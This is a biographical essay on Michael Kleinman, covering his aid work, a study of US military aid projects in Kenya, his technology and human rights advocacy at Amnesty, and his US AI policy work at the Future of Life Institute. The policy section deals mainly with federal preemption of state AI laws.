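# Michael Kleinman: aid work, technology and human rights, and US AI policy

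## Education, aid work and research in conflict zones

Michael Kleinman is Head of US Policy at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit founded in 2014 that works to reduce extreme risks from AI and other powerful technologies. He came to AI policy from humanitarian aid, having worked in Afghanistan, Sudan and Iraq. He also made grants for a foundation, ran a company that conducted surveys in countries affected by conflict, and later held posts at Amnesty International USA and Meta. He studied at Yale College and Harvard Law School. A different Michael Kleinman is a professor of public health at the University of California, Irvine.

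The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that applies statistics to evidence of human rights abuses, gives the fullest list of Kleinman's early jobs. SourceWatch's wiki entry *Michael Kleinman*, which reproduces an August 2009 biography, gives the order of his overseas posts and includes some work that HRDAG omits. Few of the jobs have published dates.

| Organisation | Post, with dates where known |
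|---|---|
| Harvard Program on Humanitarian Policy and Conflict Research | Project leader, before he went overseas |
| CARE Afghanistan | Advocacy coordinator |
| CARE Sudan and South Sudan | Sudan policy and advocacy coordinator |
| CARE, East and Central Africa | Regional advocacy adviser |
| International Relief and Development, Iraq | Programme operations officer |
| Humanitarian organisations and research institutions | Consultant, after his return to the United States |
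| Humanity United | Investment manager by August 2009; also Director of Investments |
| Orange Door Research | Founder and chief executive |
| HRDAG | Advisory board member, 2015 to 2021 |
| Amnesty International USA, Meta, then FLI | Technology and human rights, then AI policy |

The Harvard project concerned how international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies may fight, applies to the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Kleinman's three posts at CARE, an international aid organisation, were all in advocacy. Advocacy staff collect what their colleagues in the field see and take it to governments, donors, the UN and armed forces, asking them, for example, to reopen a road or keep soldiers away from aid convoys. They do not usually run clinics or hand out food themselves. The agency depends on the goodwill of authorities it may also have to criticise, and a government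 that dislikes the criticism can refuse visas or shut the programme down. In Iraq he moved to operations, which usually means managing the staffing, money and supplies for projects.

Two publications from 2009 and 2010 bear the name Michael Kleinman and are very probably his. None of his biographies lists them, so the attribution is unconfirmed and is based on how well they match his career. By August 2009 he had come back from Iraq and worked as a consultant to research institutions on conflict, and he had earlier covered Sudan and East Africa for CARE.

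*Tough choices for agencies expelled from Darfur* (Kleinman, 2009) is about the expulsion of aid agencies from Darfur, in western Sudan. On 4 March 2009 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Sudan's president, Omar Bashir. The government revoked the licences of ten foreign aid agencies the same day and expelled three more soon after. The thirteen, which included CARE, had together provided health care to 1.5 million people. The remaining agencies could try to take over the work, and people in the camps badly needed them to. But Kleinman worried that if they rushed to fill the gaps, the government would learn that it could expel any agency it found troublesome without consequence. He wanted aid agencies, donors and the UN to agree, before the next restriction, on which conditions they would refuse.

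Kleinman had put the problem more sharply on a Change.org blog. *What Lengths Should Aid Groups Go to Return to Darfur?* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2009) summarised his question: what should charities do if Sudan let them back in but told them to stop work on gender-based violence, or to encourage displaced people to go home whatever the danger? He did not say exactly where they should draw the line. The proposal is also difficult because a joint refusal lasts only until one agency breaks it, and patients suffer the consequences.

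### The Kenya study

In the second, much longer publication, *Winning Hearts and Minds?*, Bradbury and Kleinman (2010) asked whether aid from an army makes anyone safer. They studied hearts and minds projects, which are aid projects that a military runs or pays for to win a population's goodwill and so improve security. Mark Bradbury is an independent analyst of the Horn of Africa. The two wrote the study for the Feinstein International Center at Tufts University, which was comparing Kenya with five provinces of Afghanistan.

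In October 2002 the United States set up a task force for the Horn of Africa, soon based in Djibouti, to capture or kill militants it expected to flee there from Afghanistan. Few came, and the force's commanders sent its engineers and Civil Affairs teams, groups of four or five soldiers who deal with civilians, to repair schools, drill wells and treat livestock. One officer told the researchers that the force did this work "because it's something they can do". In Kenya it stationed one team in Garissa, in North Eastern province, and another at a naval base near Lamu, on the coast. Both areas border Somalia and have large Muslim populations with old grievances against the Kenyan state. American troops were not fighting in either area, unlike in Afghanistan and Iraq.

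The projects were based on the assumption that aid, such as a new school, would make villagers think better of the United States, and that this goodwill would improve security by making them less likely to shelter its enemies or join them. Some officers also hoped the projects would reduce the poverty they blamed for extremism and bring a weak Kenyan state into places it had neglected.

To test this, five researchers held seventy interviews with American, British and Kenyan officials, aid workers and academics, beginning in September 2008. Between February and April 2009 they visited project sites in Garissa, Wajir and Lamu districts, and two more in the Rift Valley. There they held a further sixty-eight interviews and twelve group discussions with local leaders, officials, school boards, young people and businesspeople. They also compiled a list of at least 151 projects between 2003 and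 2009, which cost at least $6.9 million, excluding the cost of keeping the troops there. By comparison, the United States spent $1.3 billion on HIV/AIDS in Kenya between 2004 and 2008.

After protests in 2003 and 2004, the soldiers changed their manner, consulted more and moved into a hotel in Garissa, where they went about town unarmed on a mission code-named "Operation Take Tea". People came to tolerate them. Bradbury and Kleinman considered this some tactical success for the military, since a tolerated team can make contacts and learn about an area it may one day need to enter. They doubted how much of the tolerance was due to the aid, because the American embassy and local politicians had also lobbied on the teams' behalf.

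The first problem was that the aid did not produce goodwill, partly because some of the work was done badly. At Raya, a village near Garissa, the team ignored advice to drill near the river, spent two months on a borehole and struck salty water. Soldiers had kept the residents away from the site, and the residents would not use the water until the Marines drank some in front of them. The solar pump broke down after three months. Rumours spread in the province that the wells were a cover for burying nuclear waste.

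Better projects helped to a limited extent. At Shanta Abaq, where a similar rumour had reached the Kenyan parliament, villagers insisted on watching the drilling and were pleased with their well in the end. People in Lamu mostly liked the new schools. Yet many who welcomed a project asked why soldiers had brought it, and said the Americans were there to watch Somalia and Al Qaeda. They based their opinion of the United States on events in Iraq, Afghanistan and Palestine and on the American role in Somalia, which they followed on the BBC and Al Jazeera. This is the strongest part of the study, because it suggests that even competent projects would have had a limited effect on how people saw the United States.

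Whatever goodwill the projects earned, they had little to do with what made people feel unsafe. People on the coast talked about drugs, crime and the loss of land, while those in the northeast talked about clashes over water and pasture and about the Kenyan army, which had carried out massacres there in the 1980s. Some feared that the Americans would draw an attack, though the researchers found no evidence that any project had led to one.

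An episode on Pate Island, near Lamu, shows how weak the link can be. Early in 2002, before the task force existed, Marines flew in daily to renovate the primary school at Faza. Fazul Abdullah Mohammed, the most wanted Al Qaeda operative in East Africa, was living under a false name a short walk away in Siyu, where he planned the bombing of a hotel at Kikambala that November. Residents told the researchers that he had married into the community and that nobody would have allowed it had they known who he was. They had good reason to say this to foreigners even if it was false. But if they were telling the truth, he stayed hidden because they did not know who he was, not because they sympathized with Al Qaeda, and more sympathy for America would not have exposed him.

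The task force also tended to put its projects where it was safe to work. When the threat along the Somali border rose in 2006, the task force started twenty projects on the coast and only two in North Eastern province. Politicians also steered projects towards their own constituencies. Bradbury and Kleinman judged the projects too few and too small to affect poverty, and they questioned whether a new building could repair relations with a state that people knew mainly through its soldiers.

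Overall, they found no evidence of strategic gains, either against terrorism or for stability. They called their conclusions about the effect on hearts and minds provisional because the projects were small, scattered and short of resources. This caveat is serious, since the failure of a thin programme to show an effect is weak evidence about what a large one might do. The team also had no survey from before 2003 to use as a baseline, and it could not separate the effect of the wells and schools from that of the special forces and military training in the same region. Its interviews show how people reasoned, but not how many reasoned that way.

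Some of the study's evidence is more favourable to the teams. Researchers working for the US aid agency USAID found a warmer attitude in 2008, and about 70 per cent of callers to a local radio programme with the American ambassador supported the teams. The callers were not a random sample, but Bradbury and Kleinman acknowledged that they might have recorded opinion at a low point, when projects had dwindled.

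Rear Admiral Philip Greene, who took command of the task force in February 2008, had already questioned whether scattered projects could improve security at all, and approved around ten where his predecessor had approved more than a hundred. Bradbury (2010) wrote *Do they think we're stupid?* alone a few months after the study came out, and was blunter than the joint text. He recalled a sheikh in Garissa who wanted to know why the most powerful country in the world had come all that way to repair a public latrine. A later Pentagon investigation also criticized the military's aid work in Africa. The Nation concluded from it, in *The Pentagon's Humanitarian Activities in Africa Are a Complete Failure*, that many projects might be "orphaned, ill-planned and undocumented".

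### Humanity United and Orange Door Research

By the time the Kenya study appeared, Kleinman was working for Humanity United, a foundation in the Omidyar Group, the philanthropic network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. HRDAG gives his title as Director of Investments, while the Future of Life Institute's *Michael Kleinman* calls him a "foundation program officer". Some foundations call their grants investments, and a program officer finds organisations worth funding and follows what they do with the money, so the two titles may describe much the same work at different ranks. Amnesty International USA's *Michael Kleinman*, a biography from his early years at Amnesty, says his work at the foundation focused on the intersection of technology and human rights, while a later Amnesty International USA biography says he oversaw its grantmaking in West Africa, and he could well have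 done both.

He then founded Orange Door Research, which collected survey data on development and humanitarian conditions in conflict-affected countries. Its clients were donors, NGOs and international bodies, including the UN and the World Bank. In such surveys, households typically report what they eat and earn, whether they have had to move, how safe they feel and whether aid has reached them. Agencies need the answers to decide where to send help, and donors can learn from them whether it did any good.

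War makes such answers hard to get. A sound survey draws its sample from a list of the population, so that everyone has a known chance of selection, but in a conflict the list soon becomes inaccurate. Kenya's North Eastern province had about 1.4 million inhabitants when Bradbury and Kleinman wrote, and the Dadaab camp there held more than 255,000 Somali refugees. A sample that left out the camp would have missed a population nearly a fifth the size of the province's own. Interviewers also cannot safely reach the most violent districts, so average conditions look better in the results than they are. Telephone surveys avoid dangerous travel but leave out people without a phone or a signal, who are often the poorest.

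People in conflict zones may also give a stranger inaccurate answers. In Garissa, many residents thought the American aid teams were spies, and a researcher with a questionnaire can expect the same suspicion. Frightened people give the answers that seem safe, and people hoping for aid may exaggerate their need. Local interviewers can ease the distrust, although in a divided town their own clan or religion may affect what people tell them.

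HRDAG, whose advisory board Kleinman joined in 2015, works on the related problem of counting victims when every list of them is incomplete. One method is to compare lists. If one organisation has recorded 100 deaths and another 80, and 40 names appear on both, the second list includes 40 per cent of the first. If it also includes 40 per cent of all deaths, the total is about 200, of which the two lists together name 140. This estimate holds only if deaths on the first list are no more likely than others to appear on the second. In a war they often are more likely, because both organisations tend to hear about a killing in a town with a road and a telephone, while both may miss one in a remote village.

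## Technology and human rights at Amnesty International, then Meta

Amnesty International opened a branch near San Francisco in November 2017. Its Silicon Valley Initiative there dealt with how large technology companies affect human rights. Rights groups were moving to California because they were making no progress in Washington and hoped that the companies' staff would help them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Silicon Valley employees increasingly push companies on ethics* (2018). In June 2018 Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, after more than 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work. Patrick Ball, director of research at HRDAG, which Kleinman was then advising, told the newspaper that executives of a listed company cannot turn down an obvious sale unless there is pressure against it, such as employees leaving or public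 embarrassment.

The Initiative was part of Amnesty Tech, a global team. *The Journey of Amnesty Tech* (Baker, 2022) traces the team's history to 2012. At first, most Amnesty researchers regarded surveillance as a hazard of human rights work, and the team had to persuade them to document it as a violation, as they would an unlawful detention. By mid-2020, the team had fifteen people in seven countries and had worked with dissenting Google employees against Dragonfly, the company's plan for a censored search engine in China.

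Danielle Cass, who had earlier set up USAID's first presence in Silicon Valley, directed the Initiative before Kleinman. She held the post in February 2018, according to BAIL's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an account of a dinner at her home. Amnesty International USA's May 2019 job advertisement, *Director of Silicon Valley Initiative*, was for someone to represent Amnesty to engineers and executives, recruit them to its campaigns and start a fund for ambitious inventions in human rights work. The director would report to both the American section and Amnesty's international headquarters. Kleinman had taken over by July 2020, but his start date is not public. In 2017 he had co-written a Guardian article, listed by the research institute Data & Society, about doubts that technology was a cure-all in human rights work.

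Amnesty called Kleinman Director of Technology and Human Rights at Amnesty International USA in July 2022, but the American section was still using his Silicon Valley title in December 2023. By March 2024 he was Senior Director of Technology and Human Rights. On a podcast that month, summarised in Hayles's *Tech, Human Rights, and the Ethical Challenges of AI* (2024), he described his job as leading a team at Amnesty International USA, acting as the main contact between the worldwide movement and companies such as Meta, Google and Microsoft, and helping Amnesty work out what new technologies would mean for human rights. His team also covered online harassment, privacy and access to information about abortion, according to a later Amnesty biography.

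Being the main contact put him in an awkward position. If a platform wrongly closes an activist's account, someone at Amnesty can help by contacting the company, which is more likely to listen if relations are good. But Amnesty also wanted governments to restrict these companies' main source of income.

### Privacy and surveillance

In July 2020, days before the heads of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google were due to testify to Congress, Kleinman published *Tech's Dominant Power Undermines Our Human Right to Privacy* (Kleinman, 2020). The companies argue that collecting people's data cannot violate their privacy, because people agree to it in exchange for services. Kleinman replied that agreement means little when people cannot realistically refuse. Google had 88 per cent of the American search market and Facebook had 223 million American users, and he thought people relied on such services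 too much to leave. He wanted to stop companies from requiring users to let their personal data be used for marketing, and to use antitrust law against the companies' dominance.

His argument is stronger for social networks, where people who leave lose touch with the friends who stay, than for search engines, which anyone can change in a minute. The proposed rule would let users refuse tracking and keep the service. Facebook and Google earn most of their money from advertising, so they might respond by charging fees or offering less. Both companies had disputed a 2019 Amnesty report that made much the same case about their business model, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (BHRRC) noted in *Facebook & Google's surveillance poses unprecedented danger to human rights* (2019). Kleinman expected more reassurance from them and did not trust it, comparing Facebook's wish to help write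 federal privacy law to a fox offering to guard the henhouse.

Two years later the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and data people had shared expecting advertisers to use it could now help a prosecutor. In Amnesty International USA's *Statement on Social Media Companies' Obligations to Protect User Privacy* (2022), Kleinman asked platforms to audit any data that could reveal a search for abortion services or a visit near a clinic, and to promise not to answer law enforcement requests about abortion. That promise would be hard to keep because an American company cannot simply ignore a valid court order, so users would be safer if platforms did not hold the data.

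Governments can also buy surveillance tools. According to 3 Sided Cube, the digital agency behind the podcast, Amnesty Tech found in October 2019 that two Moroccan human rights defenders had been attacked with Pegasus, spyware made by NSO Group. In a June 2021 letter to the National Security Council, Kleinman and Joanne Lin, Amnesty's head of government relations in the United States, asked the government to halt sales of surveillance equipment until there were proper human rights rules. Amnesty International (2021) accepted that police and intelligence agencies may legitimately watch particular suspects. But secrecy made it almost impossible for activists to learn who had targeted them or to get redress, so Kleinman and Lin wanted officials to refuse an export licence wherever there was a substantial risk of abuse. They exempted encryption tools and legitimate security research, which protect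 people from spyware.

In the same letter, Kleinman and Lin called for a ban on facial recognition for identification, which compares one face with many, but not for verification, as when a phone checks a face against its owner's. They argued that scanning every face within a camera's range can never be a necessary or proportionate intrusion, and that people who expect to be scanned may stay away from protests. These are good reasons to ban live scanning of crowds, but weaker reasons to stop police from comparing a single photograph of a suspect with existing records, which the proposed ban would also cover.

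### The workshop on non-disclosure agreements

In April 2022 Amnesty and the human rights organisation JustLabs held a two-day workshop on surveillance of activists and on overly broad non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) at large technology companies. An NDA is a contract that bars someone, often an employee, from revealing certain information. Kleinman worked on the NDA problem with academics, funders, researchers and human rights practitioners, and described the results in an OpenGlobalRights interview, *A collaborative and creative step to address overly broad NDAs*.

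Kleinman started from the premise that outsiders know little about the companies they depend on. A platform can change its algorithm or content rules, which changes what people see and whom they can reach, often without their knowledge. The public therefore relies on whistleblowers, and he saw NDAs as one of the main tools companies use to keep them quiet. Companies sometimes ask journalists and outside researchers to sign NDAs too.

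Suppose an engineer discovers that a change to a platform's ranking system is spreading threats against a minority in one country. Outsiders can see the threats but not the change that is spreading them. If her NDA covers everything she learns at work, she may fear a lawsuit and keep quiet. The company can then blame a few users, and the people in danger cannot show that the company made the problem worse or press it to reverse the change.

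An NDA can deter employees from speaking out even if no court would enforce it. Kleinman pointed out that in California an NDA cannot legally stop an employee from talking about sexual harassment. But many people never read the contract or cannot follow its legal language, and employees who do not know about an exception will act as if it did not exist. New graduates also have little power to negotiate. He advised them to read the NDA anyway, learn its legal limits and prepare carefully before becoming whistleblowers. Amnesty was already working with the Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers and had helped produce the Tech Worker Handbook.

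Kleinman had arrived thinking that NDAs were too narrow a subject, since companies have other ways to control information. He changed his mind as the group discussed how much speech NDAs prevent. He was also sceptical of an exercise in which participants drew on a picture of a dashboard, with levers and dials, to show the tensions that a proposed solution would have to manage. He later thought the exercise had kept them from repeating themselves, because they had to set priorities and spell out cause and effect.

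The workshop participants produced a two-part plan. The first part was to teach technology workers, including people still being recruited, what their NDAs could and could not forbid. The second was to collect NDAs from different companies, compare them with the legal protections in each jurisdiction, write a better model agreement and campaign for laws based on it. Some of the participants wrote the plan up as a draft concept note and sent it to a donor. When Kleinman gave the interview, they were still discussing funding and the model NDA had not been written.

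Kleinman accepted that companies have legitimate secrets, and that a rival should not get source code or the design of an unreleased product because an employee changed jobs. His ideal NDA would protect intellectual property and trade secrets, but would never stop anyone from speaking about sexual or racial discrimination or harassment, and would leave room to reveal decisions with very large consequences for the public. He did not say exactly where to draw the line, which he thought needed more research.

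The line is hard to draw in the engineer's case because the workings of the ranking system are both valuable to competitors and evidence of harm. One compromise is to let employees take such evidence to the authorities but not to the press. In the US, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already does some of this by protecting people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected breach of the law. But a ranking change that spreads threats may not be illegal, in which case this protection does not help.

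### Generative AI

On 30 May 2023, more than 350 AI professionals, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kleinman and his Amnesty colleague Eliza Campbell responded in an Al Jazeera article, which Amnesty reprinted as *Companies must act now to ensure responsible development of artificial intelligence* (2023). They called it a "brutal double irony" that the people giving the warning had built the technology and that their companies already had the power to make it safer.

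This was fair to the executives but less fair to the academics who signed, since they had no AI company to run. An executive could also reply that a global effort is needed because a company that slows down alone will fall behind its rivals. Campbell and Kleinman wrote about harms that had already appeared, such as early versions of ChatGPT suggesting that Indigenous women were "worth" less than other people. They did not discuss whether extinction was a real danger.

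Their remedy was human rights due diligence, a process in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not legally binding. A company looks for harm its product causes or might cause, discloses what it finds, reduces the harm and compensates or otherwise helps the people affected. Campbell and Kleinman wanted AI companies to start at once and to involve marginalised communities while designing their products. They also asked human rights organisations to do their own research, especially while regulation was lacking.

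They acknowledged that many of the worst effects of social media and mobile phones had been nearly impossible to predict, and gave the example of Facebook's role in the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya in Myanmar in 2017. A check before launch would probably miss harms of this kind. Much therefore depends on whether a company keeps looking after launch and will change a profitable product when it finds something, which a voluntary process cannot force it to do.

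Amnesty looked for the same process among venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies. With BHRRC, it examined two accelerators, which give start-ups early money and training, and the ten largest venture capital firms that had invested in generative AI. Amnesty International's *Silicon Shadows* (2023) reports that three of the twelve had a public commitment to responsible technology. Only one mentioned an explicit commitment to human rights, and only one said it checked for human rights problems before investing.

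These figures come from the firms' public documents, mainly their websites, and a firm may do checks that it does not publish. Amnesty and BHRRC wrote to all twelve firms in May 2023 and again that November, and none replied. The results are therefore better evidence of secrecy than of what the firms do. Amnesty International's *Risky Business* (2021) had also found that most leading venture capital firms failed to carry out adequate human rights due diligence.

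Kleinman blamed the industry's record on "a lack of will" in *Venture Capitalists Don't Care About Human Rights Abuses, Amnesty Report Shows*, a Motherboard article on the earlier study. Some investors reject the idea itself. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, one of the twelve firms, had listed "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names of a long campaign against technology. Another objection is that investors often buy into a start-up before anyone knows how people will use its product. The UN principles partly address this because they call for continuing checks, but a firm with a small stake may have little power to act on what it learns.

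By the March 2024 podcast, Kleinman was describing AI as a series of trade-offs, with real benefits as well as harms. As Hayles reported, he worried that models learn racism and misogyny from their training data, and that people who come to rely on AI assistants will take on the assistants' biases. Generative AI also makes it easy to produce false material in bulk, and he did not think there was a simple way to limit this without damaging freedom of expression. On surveillance, he said that governments and companies had long been able to collect more messages and posts than their analysts could read. That shortage of analysts had protected people, but it no longer does once a model can read and summarise the material.

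### Meta

Kleinman then worked at Meta, the owner of Facebook. The only public source for his time there is his Future of Life Institute (FLI) biography, which lists him on Meta's AI Policy team between Amnesty and FLI but gives no dates, duties or reasons for joining or leaving. He probably moved to Meta after 28 March 2024, because he still had his Amnesty title when the podcast came out that day.

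According to Meta's undated job advertisement *Public Policy Manager, AI Policy*, the team develops the company's positions on AI regulation and keeps them in line with its product plans. The team also follows new policy questions, prepares briefings and deals with universities, research centres and civil society organisations. It is not publicly known which of these tasks Kleinman did.

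## Head of US Policy at the Future of Life Institute

FLI calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, and has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. In late 2025 it gathered hundreds of prominent signatories for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would reason better than any human. According to Combs, in *'Protect what's human'*, they included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, the conservative activist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

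Kleinman's start date at FLI is not public. He made his earliest known statement as Head of US Policy on 3 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025), a newsletter from that July celebrating a victory in the Senate, covered what three of his colleagues had said on the issue but did not mention him. He may have joined after July, though a newsletter need not mention everyone. He still holds the post, and signed a statement under that title on 5 November 2026.

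The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* lists staff titles but not duties. Jason Van Beek is Chief Government Affairs Officer and Dalia Hashad is Chief State Affairs Officer. In most such organisations, government affairs staff meet members of Congress and their aides to argue for changes to bills, and state affairs staff do the same with governors and state legislators. A head of policy works out which laws the organisation should support and defends them in public. Kleinman's statements fit that description, although the jobs overlap, and Van Beek also spoke to the press in 2025 about a proposed ban on state AI laws.

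### Federal preemption and the moratorium

Kleinman's main subject at FLI has been federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also list in a statute the kinds of state law it displaces, and courts sometimes infer that federal rules are thorough enough to leave states no room to regulate a field. When state laws are preempted, a federal rule usually replaces them.

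In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to displace state AI laws without any such replacement. In May the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state and local enforcement of laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) points out that the moratorium would have blocked state laws even where no federal rule conflicted with them.

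A group of 260 state lawmakers from all fifty states wrote to Congress opposing the provision, as did forty state attorneys general and more than 140 organisations. Van Beek told the Washington Post that a nail salon in the capital would have more rules to follow than AI companies. The provision's supporters renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years, exempted laws that do not single out AI, and limited it to states that accepted new federal money for broadband. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

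The count exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption itself, because a senator who wanted a narrower provision could also vote to remove this very broad one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, wrote in *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) that many Republicans and one or two influential Democrats still favoured preemption that November. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were by then trying to add preemption to the annual defence bill. The text Congress released on 7 December left it out.

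### Kleinman's case for state laws

Kleinman set out his case in two short statements. In the first, *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation* (Kleinman, 2025), he welcomed SB 53, a California law that Governor Gavin Newsom had just signed. The law requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. FLI published the second, *Statement: Head of US Policy on the White House AI legislative recommendations* (Jones, 2026), two days after the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to preempt state AI laws.

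He starts from the premise that Americans want limits on AI. In October 2025 he said that 82 per cent of Republicans think there should be limits on what AI is allowed to do, and that more than 70 per cent of voters support government action to set safety standards. He did not give the poll's name, sponsor or question wording, so readers cannot check either figure. In March FLI introduced his statement by claiming that "poll after poll" had found support for preemption only among big technology companies, again without naming a poll.

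The wording matters because few people would tell a pollster that AI should have no limits. Someone who wants a single national law would also answer the same way as someone who wants fifty state laws. If the figures are right, they are evidence that people want regulation, but not that they want it from the states.

Kleinman's next premise, that Congress has not set safety standards for advanced AI, was true when he wrote and remained true in late November 2026. He said that SB 53 had begun to give AI the same safeguards that already apply to drug companies, aircraft manufacturers and "your local sandwich shop". The comparison overstates the law's strength, because SB 53 mostly makes developers disclose what they are doing. A drug company must satisfy a regulator that its product is safe before selling it, and an inspector can close a dirty kitchen. Kleinman acknowledged that more work remained.

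He concluded from these premises that states must keep "filling the void" until there are strong federal standards. In March he added that a framework with preemption but "without meaningful guardrails" would be a handout to large technology companies. The statements imply that state laws are a stopgap and leave room for a deal in which Congress preempts some of them in return for strong federal rules, though he has not said that he would accept one.

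He was much harsher in March. He accused David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, of working to stop states from protecting their citizens and trying to block child safety legislation in Utah. He emphasized families, jobs and children over the extreme risks that are FLI's main concern, mentioning only briefly that AI "threatens to replace humans wholesale".

### One national standard, or a gradual division

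The best argument against him is that the strictest large state sets AI rules for the whole country, although nobody outside it voted for the legislators who wrote them. This happens because a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, and cannot sensibly train a different one for each state. If two states have incompatible requirements, the developer may have to withdraw from one of them. Even compatible laws are expensive to follow when each has its own definitions, forms and deadlines. Early state rules may also push a new technology in the wrong direction and be hard to undo.

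Support for a national standard extends beyond the companies. TechNet, a network of technology executives, wants clear national rules to avoid "a patchwork of conflicting state regulation". Scott Peters, a Democratic congressman from California, has argued for uniform standards over a "fifty-state patchwork". In *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, Maldonado (2026) of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, counted a federal standard among the strengths of a later bill.

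The strength of this argument depends on whether the state laws conflict. If one state wants an incident report within three days and another within two weeks, a developer can satisfy both by reporting within three days. But it cannot comply with both states' laws if one forbids what the other requires. More than 130 groups and individuals argued in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) that states had passed very few regulatory laws and had deliberately harmonised them. They were campaigning against preemption, but Bullock, who is more sympathetic to it, also found in November 2025 that state AI laws then in force put no significant burden on developers.

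Bullock takes a middle position. He thinks the federal government should ideally be the main regulator of the most advanced AI because developing it is largely interstate commerce. But he wants Congress to preempt narrow, well-understood kinds of state law, one at a time, after deciding on its own rules for the same subject. For example, a federal law with whistleblower protections and transparency duties would displace state whistleblower and transparency laws for companies building the most advanced models, but would leave state laws on self-driving cars in place.

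Bullock's evidence is the history of electricity regulation. He thinks Congress is in much the same position with AI as it was with electricity in the 1880s, when American homes first had electric power. A generator could then serve customers only a few miles away, and cities did most of the regulating. States began to take over in 1907. After alternating current made it possible to sell power over long distances, Congress gave a federal commission authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales in 1935, but states still license electricians. Nobody in the 1880s could have worked out that division between federal and state authority.

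This is a good reason to distrust a ten-year ban on nearly all state AI laws. It is a less useful guide to timing, because AI is changing much faster than electricity did, and the gradual method needs Congress to legislate repeatedly. Bullock concedes that polarisation has made that harder.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

Kleinman's test, that preemption must come with meaningful guardrails, clearly applied to a draft bill released three months later. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to sign on, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

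The draft covered frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish how they judge whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to explain how they protect unreleased models from theft and handle the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) adds that the draft required outside audits twice a year and reports of critical incidents to federal regulators. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also lists whistleblower protections.

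In return, states would lose for three years the power to regulate the development of AI models, but could still regulate how people use and deploy them. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal duties. The bill would also preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI content.

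Kleinman did not define "meaningful", so whether the draft passes his test depends on what he meant by it. If federal rules need only be as strong as the state rules they replace, the draft does well on frontier safety, since it kept the main duties of SB 53 and added audits. It does worse on training data and watermarking, where California would lose rules it already had. If "meaningful" requires the kind of control governments have over medicines, the draft fails. Demand Progress and the other signatories objected that it would not require any company to make its product safe or keep a dangerous one off the market.

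They also argued that development and deployment are hard to separate. For example, a state might forbid AI systems from helping users build a biological weapon. The law appears to regulate deployment, but the developer may be able to comply only by training the model differently, and could then claim that the state was regulating development. A state attorney general with a small budget might drop the case rather than spend years fighting over that question. The risk is real, but Congress could reduce it by defining "development" more tightly.

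Other safety groups opposed the preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called it a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it did not justify preemption. FLI did not sign the Demand Progress letter, and neither it nor Kleinman is known to have responded publicly to the draft.

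### The FRONTIER Act and the executive branch

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road" in his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill's preemption clause is closer to Bullock's model. It would bar states from putting new substantive obligations on AI developers in the areas the bill itself covers, which are risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, protections for minors, and rules for those who deploy or use AI.

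The new bill also partly addresses the complaint about dangerous products. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the federal government could restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and could fine a developer up to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying. By Kleinman's test, this is a better bargain than the June draft. But according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the bill has no channel for whistleblowers to report violations.

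The House referred the bill to committees on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no later action. Unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Trahan has meanwhile moved towards the states' side. On 19 November she called for "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. That would suit Kleinman's argument, but it would give companies much less of the uniformity they want, since each state could still add its own stricter rules. Somebody would also have to decide which laws count as more protective.

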